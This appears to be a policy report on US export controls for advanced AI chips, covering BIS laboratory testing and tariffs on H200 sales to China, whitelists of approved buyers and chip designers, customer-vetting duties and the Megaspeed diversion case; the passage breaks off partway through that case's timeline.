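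BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, by letter or by a notice on its website. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has found another. BIS could in effect suspend the whole trade this way without amending the rule.

Although BIS said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the tests would verify a chip's "performance and security", the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities, such as TPP and memory bandwidth. Such a test could catch a more powerful chip sold as an H200, or an H200 that someone had modified. But Nvidia has sold the H200 widely and its specifications are public, so most tests will presumably just confirm them.

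### Who could notice a breach?

The conditions differ a good deal in how easily anyone could find out that a company had broken them.

| Condition | Who could notice a breach | When |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ceilings | The laboratory | Before export |
| US supply first | American customers with late orders; Nvidia and its foundry | Weeks or months after the capacity has gone |
| 50% cap | The exporter; BIS, if it compares sales records with export filings | At the application or in an audit |
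| No military use | The buyer and the user; perhaps US intelligence | After delivery, if ever |
| Vetting of customers | The buyer; BIS sees only the written description | When a prohibited customer gets access |
| List of remote users | The data-centre operator | When an unlisted customer starts work |
| Limits on model weights | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise only the parties | At the transfer, though weights do not show which chips trained them |
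| Physical security | The operator and any inspector on site | During a visit, or after a theft |
| Laboratory testing | BIS, if the certificate is missing | Before export |

BIS can enforce the testing rule and the ceilings by stopping a shipment. The military, vetting and remote-use conditions apply after delivery, when the chips are in China and the people best placed to see a breach are those who committed it. Morgan Lewis warns that, in recent enforcement cases, buyers' signed assurances did not protect exporters that had ignored other warning signs. If a Chinese buyer breaks its commitments, BIS's main remedy is to refuse it further chips, which works only if the buyer still wants them.

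### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

The government has also asked for money. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could have licences to sell the H20 in China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. AMD got a similar deal for its chips.

The arrangement was informal. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief told investors the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the payment was not a condition of the licences. Tom's Hardware quoted the White House press secretary as saying that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics.

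In December 2025 Trump announced a 25% payment for the H200. This time the government used a tariff to collect it, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day before the BIS rule took effect. The tariff and the testing requirement work together:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia imports it into the United States.
2. US customs charges 25% of the chip's value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
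4. Nvidia files the certificate with BIS and exports the chip to China under its licence.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, repairs and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add exemptions. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips bound for other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

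An importer that re-exports goods can often reclaim the duty through a refund known as drawback. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out. Otherwise, Nvidia might have recovered most of the 25% duty as soon as the chips left for China.

Reuters reported a price of about $27,000 per H200, at which the tariff would be about $6,750. Nvidia told investors that it had not been able to pass any of the tariff on to customers. The tariff has therefore reduced Nvidia's profit without making the chips more expensive in China, so it does nothing to limit Chinese demand. Nvidia can probably afford it, since its gross margin across all products was 75% in the quarter to July 2026.

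Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October 2026 before stopping shipments (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). A 25% duty on those sales would be $600 million, which is modest by the standards of the AI industry.

### Are the payments legal?

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The 15% share seems to conflict with this ban. The government could argue that the payment was voluntary because it did not appear in the licences, but Trump had publicly described it as the price of granting them.

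The tariff is easier for the government to defend. Customs collects it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the charge is formally separate from BIS's decision on the licence. ArentFox Schiff suggested at the time that this might let the government collect the money without breaking ECRA. Dong replies that the government has only changed where it collects the money, and that the duty is still the price of a licence.

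The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the question open. The words "in connection with" may be broad enough to cover a charge under another statute, but the Service found no court decision that interprets them. Supporters of the tariff can argue that it is not simply a licence fee, because it may cover some chips for domestic use and would not cover chips made in the United States.

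The Supreme Court has allowed presidents to use Section 232 to impose charges on imports, and in February 2026 it contrasted the law with another statute that it held did not authorise tariffs. But this tariff fits poorly with the law's purpose, which is to deal with harmful imports. The Commerce Department's investigation found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use and falls on chips that enter the country only because BIS requires their testing there. The government's defenders answer that companies could avoid the tariff by making chips for export in the United States, which would encourage domestic production.

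Critics also rely on the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any US state. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes closely tied to exporting, striking down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports. It has allowed general taxes that exporters also pay, such as a tax on corporate income.

The government may also charge exporters a user fee for services it provides, but the fee has to roughly match those services. A charge of 25% of a chip's value does not depend on how much work BIS does. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western, told Fortune (2025) that the earlier 15% deal was clearly not a user fee and that he could only describe it as a tax. Arms manufacturers do pay the State Department an annual fee, but a statute provides for it and the amount does not depend on their sales.

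Routing the chips through the United States helps the government under ECRA but weakens its position under the Export Clause. Some court decisions suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving American soil. The H20s in the 2025 deal would have gone to China from Taiwan, whereas the H200s leave from the United States. The government can still argue that it taxes the H200s on import, not on export. Dong argues that a court should look at the practical effect. On that test the tariff seems very vulnerable, because the chips must be imported before they can be exported. Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to permit the payments, but it could not authorise a tax that violates the Constitution.

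Nvidia has little reason to challenge the payment in court, because the government could refuse the licences altogether if it lost. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see the company's records.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that a government which earns money from approvals has a reason to allow sales that might be harmful, and to ask other companies for similar payments. The increase in the payments from 15% to 25%, and their extension from the H20 to the H200, bear out the second part of that warning. There is no direct evidence for the first part, and the sums so far look too small to drive policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected that putting a price on security concerns would signal to allies and China that American security principles were negotiable.

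The Tax Policy Center, another Washington think tank, expected the charge to encourage smuggling and sales through middlemen. That risk seems smaller while Nvidia bears the cost, because the Chinese buyer saves nothing by avoiding the tariff.

### Investment in place of payment

The United States has sought investment from the Gulf states. When it announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the White House said that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The agreement thus made the UAE's access to chips part of a wider economic bargain. That access later included a system of approved buyers.

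A demand for investment in American projects is easier to defend in court than a revenue share, because the investor owns something at the end, which makes it difficult to call the investment a fee or a tax. It is also harder to verify. Customs can calculate a 25% duty exactly, but a data centre takes years to build, and an investor can count projects that it would have financed anyway. Many of the chips would already be running in the Gulf before anyone could tell whether the investor had kept its promise.

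## How do whitelists of approved buyers and makers work?

When officials license chips one sale at a time, they review the same buyer with every order. A whitelist replaces these repeated reviews with one thorough review, in which the buyer shows US officials its customer list, its security plans and sometimes its buildings. Sellers can then ship to the approved buyer without applying for a licence each time.

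Whitelisting is attractive for an agency with a queue as long as BIS's, but it makes mistakes more harmful. An error in a listing affects every shipment until somebody notices it, rather than just the one deal covered by a licence.

### The validated end user programme

The oldest of these whitelists is the validated end user (VEU) programme, which BIS opened to companies in China in 2007 and later in India. A validated end user can receive specified goods at specified sites without individual licences. The End-User Review Committee, which includes the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decides which companies to admit. It must vote unanimously to add a company but can remove one by majority vote.

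Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, probably had the most valuable listings. Both run large plants in China that depend on American machines and spare parts. When BIS restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the two companies a one-year reprieve. A year later it put their plants on the VEU list, with no end date, and their suppliers kept shipping.

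On 29 August 2025 BIS announced it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It called the arrangement a loophole, since no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. It did not accuse either company of breaking the terms. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year as a result, roughly 3% of all those it processed in 2025.

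At the end of December, Reuters reported that the government had given both companies licences for the whole of 2026. TSMC's Nanjing plant went through the same change. An annual licence keeps much of the convenience of a whitelist, because one decision covers a year of deliveries. But a plant that cost billions of dollars now depends on a 12-month permission, and officials can ask for something new at every renewal.

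### The extension to data centres

In October 2024 BIS opened the VEU programme to data centres. It was meant for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, where AI chips needed a licence but the United States had no arms embargo. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lists what an applicant had to disclose:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this;
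- any dealings with companies on US blacklists and sanctions lists;
- the physical security and cybersecurity of each site, including which employees could get at the chips;
- the layout of its network, its service providers, and its plan for keeping out prohibited suppliers;
- how much computing power each intended use required.

The applicant's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure, so a well-run company's application could fail because its government would not co-operate.

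Successful applicants would receive a letter listing the goods they could import and the conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included inspections by US officials, no access for people working for companies on the Entity List, and a ceiling on the computing power supplied to countries of concern. An approved operator could move chips between its own approved sites but not pass them to another company in the same country.

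Twice a year, the operator had to send BIS a report with an inventory of its chips, including when each delivery arrived and who received it. The report also had to describe how the operator was using its computing power and list its current customers. Foreign companies that re-exported chips to the data centre had to report the quantities and values twice a year, and BIS could compare these reports with the operator's inventory.

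These terms were stricter than the published terms for selling H200s to China, which include no inspections or regular inventories.

BIS publishes the names of validated end users, and no data centre seems to have joined the list before the data-centre programme ended in November 2026. The programme had little chance of success because applicants had only about three months to prepare security plans and get their governments' support before BIS rewrote the scheme as part of a much broader change.

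### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence for the most powerful AI chips everywhere in the world, but its exceptions, quotas and whitelists determined who could avoid the requirement. It sorted countries into three groups, usually called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
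| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK | No licence for companies that also had their headquarters in this tier |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | Licences up to a national quota, with separate routes for small orders and validated end users |
| Third | Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

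Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

Small orders did not count towards the quota. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House described this amount as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The seller still had certification and notification duties. This exception would have covered most universities and small companies, but not anyone building a large AI data centre.

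For large projects, BIS split data-centre VEU status into two kinds. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the "universal" kind, which was for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a favoured country. After a single BIS approval, such a company could build in nearly any second-tier country. It could place no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one of those countries, and no more than 25% outside the first tier. American companies had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

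The "national" kind was open to companies from outside the third tier. It covered one country at a time and allowed up to about 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, by the White House's estimate.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H200s could, as a universal validated end user (VEU), put 70,000 of them in India. An Indian competitor without VEU status would have to share a quota of about 50,000 with every other large Indian buyer that lacked it. The rule therefore gave companies a strong reason to accept US security standards, but it also gave the biggest American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

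The American companies Nvidia and Oracle still publicly opposed the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that chip and AI executives complained it would hold back development and that European Union officials worried about access to chips. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. A company in Berlin could have bought as many chips as it liked, while one in Warsaw would have needed a licence for a large order, even though both cities are in the same single market.

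Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, and the rest in January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the requirements, but the text stayed in the regulations, and Miller & Chevalier still found it there in mid-2026.

BIS removed the rule in November 2026. This ended the tiers, the exceptions for first-tier buyers and small orders, a new control on the weights of certain AI models, and both forms of data-centre VEU status. The general VEU programme remained in place, according to National Law Review (2026).

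The quotas never applied to anyone, so no one knows whether they would have slowed smuggling, pushed governments into security agreements or, as critics predicted, driven second-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers.

### Named companies in the United Arab Emirates

The Trump administration then tried a whitelist for a single country, the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Group A:5, which holds close partners, to carry out part of the 2025 US-UAE agreement on AI and investment.

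Chips bound for a country in that group would normally escape the licence requirement. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, but waived it where the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* names them:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
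- G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud group, and Core42, its cloud subsidiary;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that the two companies will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. It does not explain what that would involve. They might have to move their headquarters, register in the United States, or sell a controlling stake to Americans. The binding text doesn't mention this test, so even if the companies met it, their approval would still expire unless BIS acted.

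The expiry date gives the United States limited bargaining power. If the approval lapses, new deliveries will need a licence, but the chips that arrived in the previous nine months will still be in Abu Dhabi, so G42 has a strong incentive to order early.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal role in this decision, though either can block a VEU application. BIS says it will judge applicants case by case on US security and foreign policy interests, including each applicant's capacity to comply and track record.

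The UAE rule requires none of the inspections, inventories or customer lists that BIS had planned for data-centre VEUs. G42 may have accepted such duties in private, but outsiders can't check. A listing does not override the Entity List or the controls on weapons uses. Since November 2026, a separate rule has covered data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

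MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, is not on the list, but BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving it. MGX's suppliers must still apply, though the officials who review their applications know that their leadership prefers to approve them.

BIS expects the rule to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork costs. That will barely shorten a queue of many thousands. The rule benefits a dozen or so very large buyers, which can plan data centres without wondering when, or whether, BIS will answer a licence application.

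### Approved makers: why foundries must presume the worst

A company that cannot buy AI chips may try to design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. In late 2024, it emerged that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors contained chips made by TSMC, despite US restrictions on Huawei. The Dutch site Tweakers, citing Reuters, says the chips reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which the United States also blacklisted. The Commerce Department investigated TSMC, and Reuters' sources said the penalty could be a billion dollars or more.

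A customer can fairly easily deceive a foundry about what a chip does. The foundry receives a design and the customer's description of it. Its contract may forbid it to study the design, and even an engineer with full access can struggle to work out the chip's performance from the design file.

BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the control thresholds. A customer could also order small pieces of silicon, called dies, and have another company combine several of them in one package.

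In January 2025 BIS (2025) reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any advanced logic chip it exports is a controlled data-centre chip under 3A090.a. "Advanced" here means made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or with transistors that are not flat. These processes are about a decade old, and manufacturers use them for phones, televisions and cars as well as AI. Most of the chips affected are therefore harmless, and BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

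1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or has a provisional status that BIS calls "authorized".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer transistors than a set ceiling.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The ceiling rises over time for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

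| Date of export | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation gives no higher figure for 2028, so a literal reading would have the ceiling fall back to 30 billion for that year. This is presumably an oversight.

Nobody has to count actual transistors. The formula is

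approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area

where density is the number of transistors per square millimetre that the manufacturing process can achieve. For a package with several dies, the results are added together. Take a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a die of 250 square millimetres. The count is 25 billion, which is under the ceiling. Two such dies in one package make 50 billion, which is over it. Nvidia's H200, for comparison, has 80 billion.

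The rule's best feature is that the customer has nothing to misstate, because the foundry knows its own process and can measure the die. A customer can still split a design into separately packaged chips, each below the ceiling, and connect them later, although the combined system would lose some speed.

### Who is on the lists

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and the payments company Block. All but seven are American, counting the US arm of Britain's BAE Systems. The foundry can rely on what an approved designer says about a chip's performance. There are also 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's ASE.

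To join either list, a company applies to the same committee that handles VEU requests. The committee looks at the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies, and its home country's controls. It may also ask to inspect the premises first. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country cannot join, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to lie to foundries. The committee can suspend or revoke a listing, and a listed company must report any important change in its circumstances.

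The provisional status is for unlisted designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries. Such a designer must let the foundry report on it to BIS every quarter. The report includes the designer's name and address, the products and quantities it bought, and a completed vetting form. It is due about a month after the quarter ends. Relatively few foundries can make these chips, so BIS can learn about many designers from a few reports.

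BIS had planned to limit the provisional status to designers that had applied for full approval, starting on 13 April 2026. Six days before that date, it moved the deadline to 31 December. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that applicants needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process their requests. BIS expected the extension to produce about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

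After the deadline, an applicant keeps its provisional status for only 180 days. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 would lose it on 29 June 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then, even if BIS alone caused the delay. Half a year is not much time, given how long many exporters wait for an ordinary licence.

### What changed in November 2026

BIS's November 2026 rule closed the second and third routes, which rely on transistor counts, to any designer that is in, or has its ultimate parent in, Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that use foundries in third countries.

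A Malaysian designer with a small chip for cars must now generally get onto BIS's list. A Chinese designer cannot get onto it, so a foundry has to treat all of that designer's advanced logic chips as AI chips and apply for a licence, however ordinary the chips are. Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that within days of the rule, TSMC had reportedly stopped shipments to Chinese design companies, putting supplies of phone, television and car chips at risk.

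Small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. BIS worried that Chinese investors could set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, split an AI design into chips below the transistor ceiling, and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and 이 expected them and Samsung's foundry business to suffer.

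The rule also created a worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers that handle true 3A090.a chips from designers with neither approved nor provisional status. Holland & Knight point out that this affects Israel, which has a large chip design industry. Israeli companies cannot get provisional status because Israel is in neither of the qualifying country groups, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

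The case for these changes is reasonable, since shell companies are hard to spot and a transistor count doesn't show who owns the designer. But BIS has made its own list the only way for many harmless products to clear the controls, while it is still struggling to process applications to join.

### What a government gains from a whitelist

Whitelists can save a great deal of work because a single listing can replace many licence applications. BIS estimated that removing a few Korean-owned plants would lead to 1,000 extra applications. But the saving comes only after the review, and reviewing a whole company takes longer than reviewing one shipment. Data-centre VEU status seems to have saved no work, because no one was approved. BIS also had to postpone its own deadline for chip designers by more than eight months.

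A whitelist also gives the government bargaining power. A company that wants to avoid hundreds of separate applications will accept inspections and reporting that it might not accept for a single delivery. Removal from the whitelist is a more serious threat than refusal of one licence because it affects every later shipment.

Even so, the government may not want to carry out the threat. Cutting off Samsung and SK hynix completely would have damaged two companies from an allied country and possibly the world's supply of memory chips. BIS removed their listings but kept their plants supplied, which suggests that the threat is less credible against more important companies.

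The third benefit is better information. Besides the buyer's plans, which an exporter describes in its licence application, officials get regular inventories and customer lists that describe what the buyer has done. They can compare these with sellers' records. The reports are useful only if someone reads them, and an agency as short of licensing staff as BIS may leave most of them unread.

### The risk of favouritism and stale approvals

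The UAE list shows how much discretion choosing names for a whitelist can involve. BIS published no comparison of G42 with other Emirati companies and no explanation of why MGX deserved favourable treatment. It justified the rule partly by the UAE's export controls, but also by the country's military co-operation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These may be good reasons for a closer relationship, but they are not evidence that a particular data centre can keep its chips away from China.

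Four departments review chip designers, and BIS has published the factors they consider. But those factors included a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips and the volume of a company's trade, which favour established firms. A start-up with an honest design but no history has less evidence to offer and fewer lawyers to prepare an application, and it may run out of money while it waits.

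American companies have a further advantage in the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November 2026. A buyer with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence there, as long as the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, products, quantities and computing power. Microsoft can bring H200s into Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. One argument for the exemption is security, since US investigators and courts can easily reach an American parent company. The exemption also benefits American cloud companies, as Malaysia will almost certainly notice.

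Approvals can also go out of date. A listed company may acquire new owners, managers or customers, and it's up to the people with the strongest reason to hide a troubling change to report it. Regular inspections would help, but they take up staff time. An expiry date means officials must review the company again, which brings back some of the queue that the whitelist was supposed to remove. BIS has set expiry dates for only some companies. In the UAE, G42's approval lasts less than nine months, while those of the eight American companies have no end date.

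## How do sellers find out who the customer is?

US officials themselves review the companies on their whitelists. For other sales, they rely heavily on the seller to identify the customer, decide whether the deal needs a licence, and describe the buyer in any application. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) presents this as an exchange in which data centres and their suppliers get access to controlled chips and, in return, must look into the companies they deal with.

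### What counts as knowing

Whether a seller has broken export law often depends on what it knew. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A server maker therefore can't defend itself just by saying nobody told it the chips were going to Shanghai.

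A red flag is a sign that goods may be going to a forbidden user, place or purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives examples from BIS's guidance, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, or a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. A seller that sees a red flag has a duty to inquire. It also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

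Suppose a small web-hosting company in Osaka orders 2,000 H200s. The chips alone can draw 1.4 megawatts, so the seller should ask who will use them and where the company will get the electricity. The sale can go ahead if the answers are convincing, but if the seller ships without asking and the chips end up in China, BIS can argue that the seller knew they were going there.

BIS doesn't have to prove knowledge to impose civil penalties on a company that ships a chip without a required licence, so it can penalise a company for an honest mistake. The knowledge test matters most once the first buyer resells the chips.

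### Who sees the final customer?

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. It sells others to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo and Gigabyte, or through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but these sell mainly to resellers, most of them small firms around the world, and rarely to end customers.

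A reseller may have good commercial reasons not to tell its supplier who the customer is, since the supplier could approach that customer directly, but this secrecy is also useful to smugglers.

Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them. US law still binds the reseller, wherever it is based. BIS can fine it without its home government's help. A criminal case is harder, because the Justice Department has to indict the people responsible and another country usually has to extradite them.

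The small trader at the end of the resale chain knows the most about the customer but is the hardest to punish. Nvidia may be three sales away from the customer, though it has far more to lose.

PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* recounts how the Journal traced one of these chains. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 of them to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. The computing power went to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that lawyers considered this legal, because INF Tech rented the chips and never received them.

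Neither Aivres nor Indosat was on a blacklist. But a third of Aivres's parent company belonged to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS had blacklisted in 2023 over alleged military work.

### What goes into a vetting file

Exporters normally collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some compare these with the local company register. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose a fuller file:

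- the company's registration number and legal address;
- its parent companies, subsidiaries and ultimate owners, with the size of each stake;
- its directors, senior executives and large shareholders;
- the intended use, such as training models or renting out computing power;
- the address where the chips will run;
- signed statements that rule out military and weapons uses.

The seller then checks the names against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and several others. It can also compare the intended use with the customer's line of business.

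Details of a data centre are probably harder to fake than a signed statement. The operator needs a building, cooling and a large electricity supply, and the seller can ask to see the contracts for them. But a real data centre can still serve a forbidden customer, so the operator has to vet its own clients too.

Nvidia also has its own rules. Before a server builder can buy large numbers of Nvidia's systems, it has to prove that each end customer's company records go back three years and that Chinese citizens don't own most of the business, according to Financial Times reporting in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Nvidia also keeps a block list, and says it doesn't approve a sale if the server builder names a blocked company as the customer.

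Registering end customers lets Nvidia identify the customers its direct buyers sell to. Nvidia can insist on registration because its chips are scarce, and a server builder that hides its customers could lose its share of the supply. Registration also increases Nvidia's legal risk, since the more it learns about a customer, the harder it becomes to claim ignorance if the chips are diverted. The ban on self-blinding is meant to stop companies from avoiding that risk by not asking about their customers.

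### The blacklist and its gaps

Vetting also depends on the government keeping its blacklists up to date. The End-User Review Committee, which handles the whitelists, also decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, the reverse of the rule for validated end users, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). That notice said the committee makes "all decisions" about the list, but a September 2025 Federal Register document says it "generally" makes them, which leaves room for somebody else to decide.

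BIS added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Warren that the Senate Banking Committee published. It added none for more than 13 months after 9 October 2025. Warren cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing over 100 companies that officials considered security risks. The pause began shortly before the trade truce between the United States and China, so diplomacy is a likely reason.

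BIS ended the pause on 23 November 2026 by listing seven companies connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company.

Even a frequently updated blacklist can be slow to include subsidiaries. BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, two years after it added Inspur itself. Inspur had used some of them to get around the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

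BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. A foreign company would face the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held 50% or more of it. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains how to do the sum:

- BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If one holds 30% and another 20%, the rule applies.
- Ownership passes down a chain. If a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a trading company, the rule covers the trading company, although the listed company's economic share in it is only 25%.
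- The rule counts ownership and not control, so a listed company that appoints the whole board but owns 49% does not trigger it.
- American companies are exempt, whoever owns them.

Aivres would have escaped on two counts, because it is an American company and Inspur's stake in its parent was only a third.

If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of its customer but can't find out how much, the rule treats this as a red flag. The seller must then settle the question, get a licence or find an exception that applies. The rule also imposes strict liability. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) warns that a seller's ignorance might reduce its penalty but would not be a complete defence.

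The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce is due to expire. The rule will return then unless BIS acts again. While the rule is suspended, sellers must still investigate suspicious ownership, but a listed parent doesn't automatically bring its subsidiaries under the Entity List.

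### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, which became the offshore arm of a gaming company in Shenzhen. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, acquired it in 2023 and renamed it. Its assets then rose from $33 million to $3 billion in one year, according to company filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its LinkedIn profile listed two to ten employees.

Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner. Trade records show that its Malaysian sister company, Speedmatrix, bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026).

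Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015, so it could satisfy a rule requiring three years of records even though its data-centre business was new. The Financial Times reported that executives at another Chinese gaming group had planned to buy an offshore shell company and turn it into a cloud provider. If that is correct, Nvidia could learn very little about how long the business had operated from the company's incorporation date.

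The register of officers may have been no more helpful. The filings name two Singaporeans, and media reports say Alice Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023. But US officials say they interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025.

Financing records were a better clue to who the customer was. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. A seller that checked those records would have learned that a Chinese company had a claim on the servers.

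Reuters later obtained internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* describes two entries involving Apex, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit seems to have covered the full price. A person familiar with the payments told Reuters that prepayment is common in the data-centre business. But deposits that large raise the question of whether Megaspeed was buying the chips on behalf of a Chinese company, which would have needed a licence under the headquarters rule.

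US authorities took about two years to go from opening an investigation to blacklisting the company. Most of these dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*:

- 2024: The Commerce Department opens an investigation.
- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
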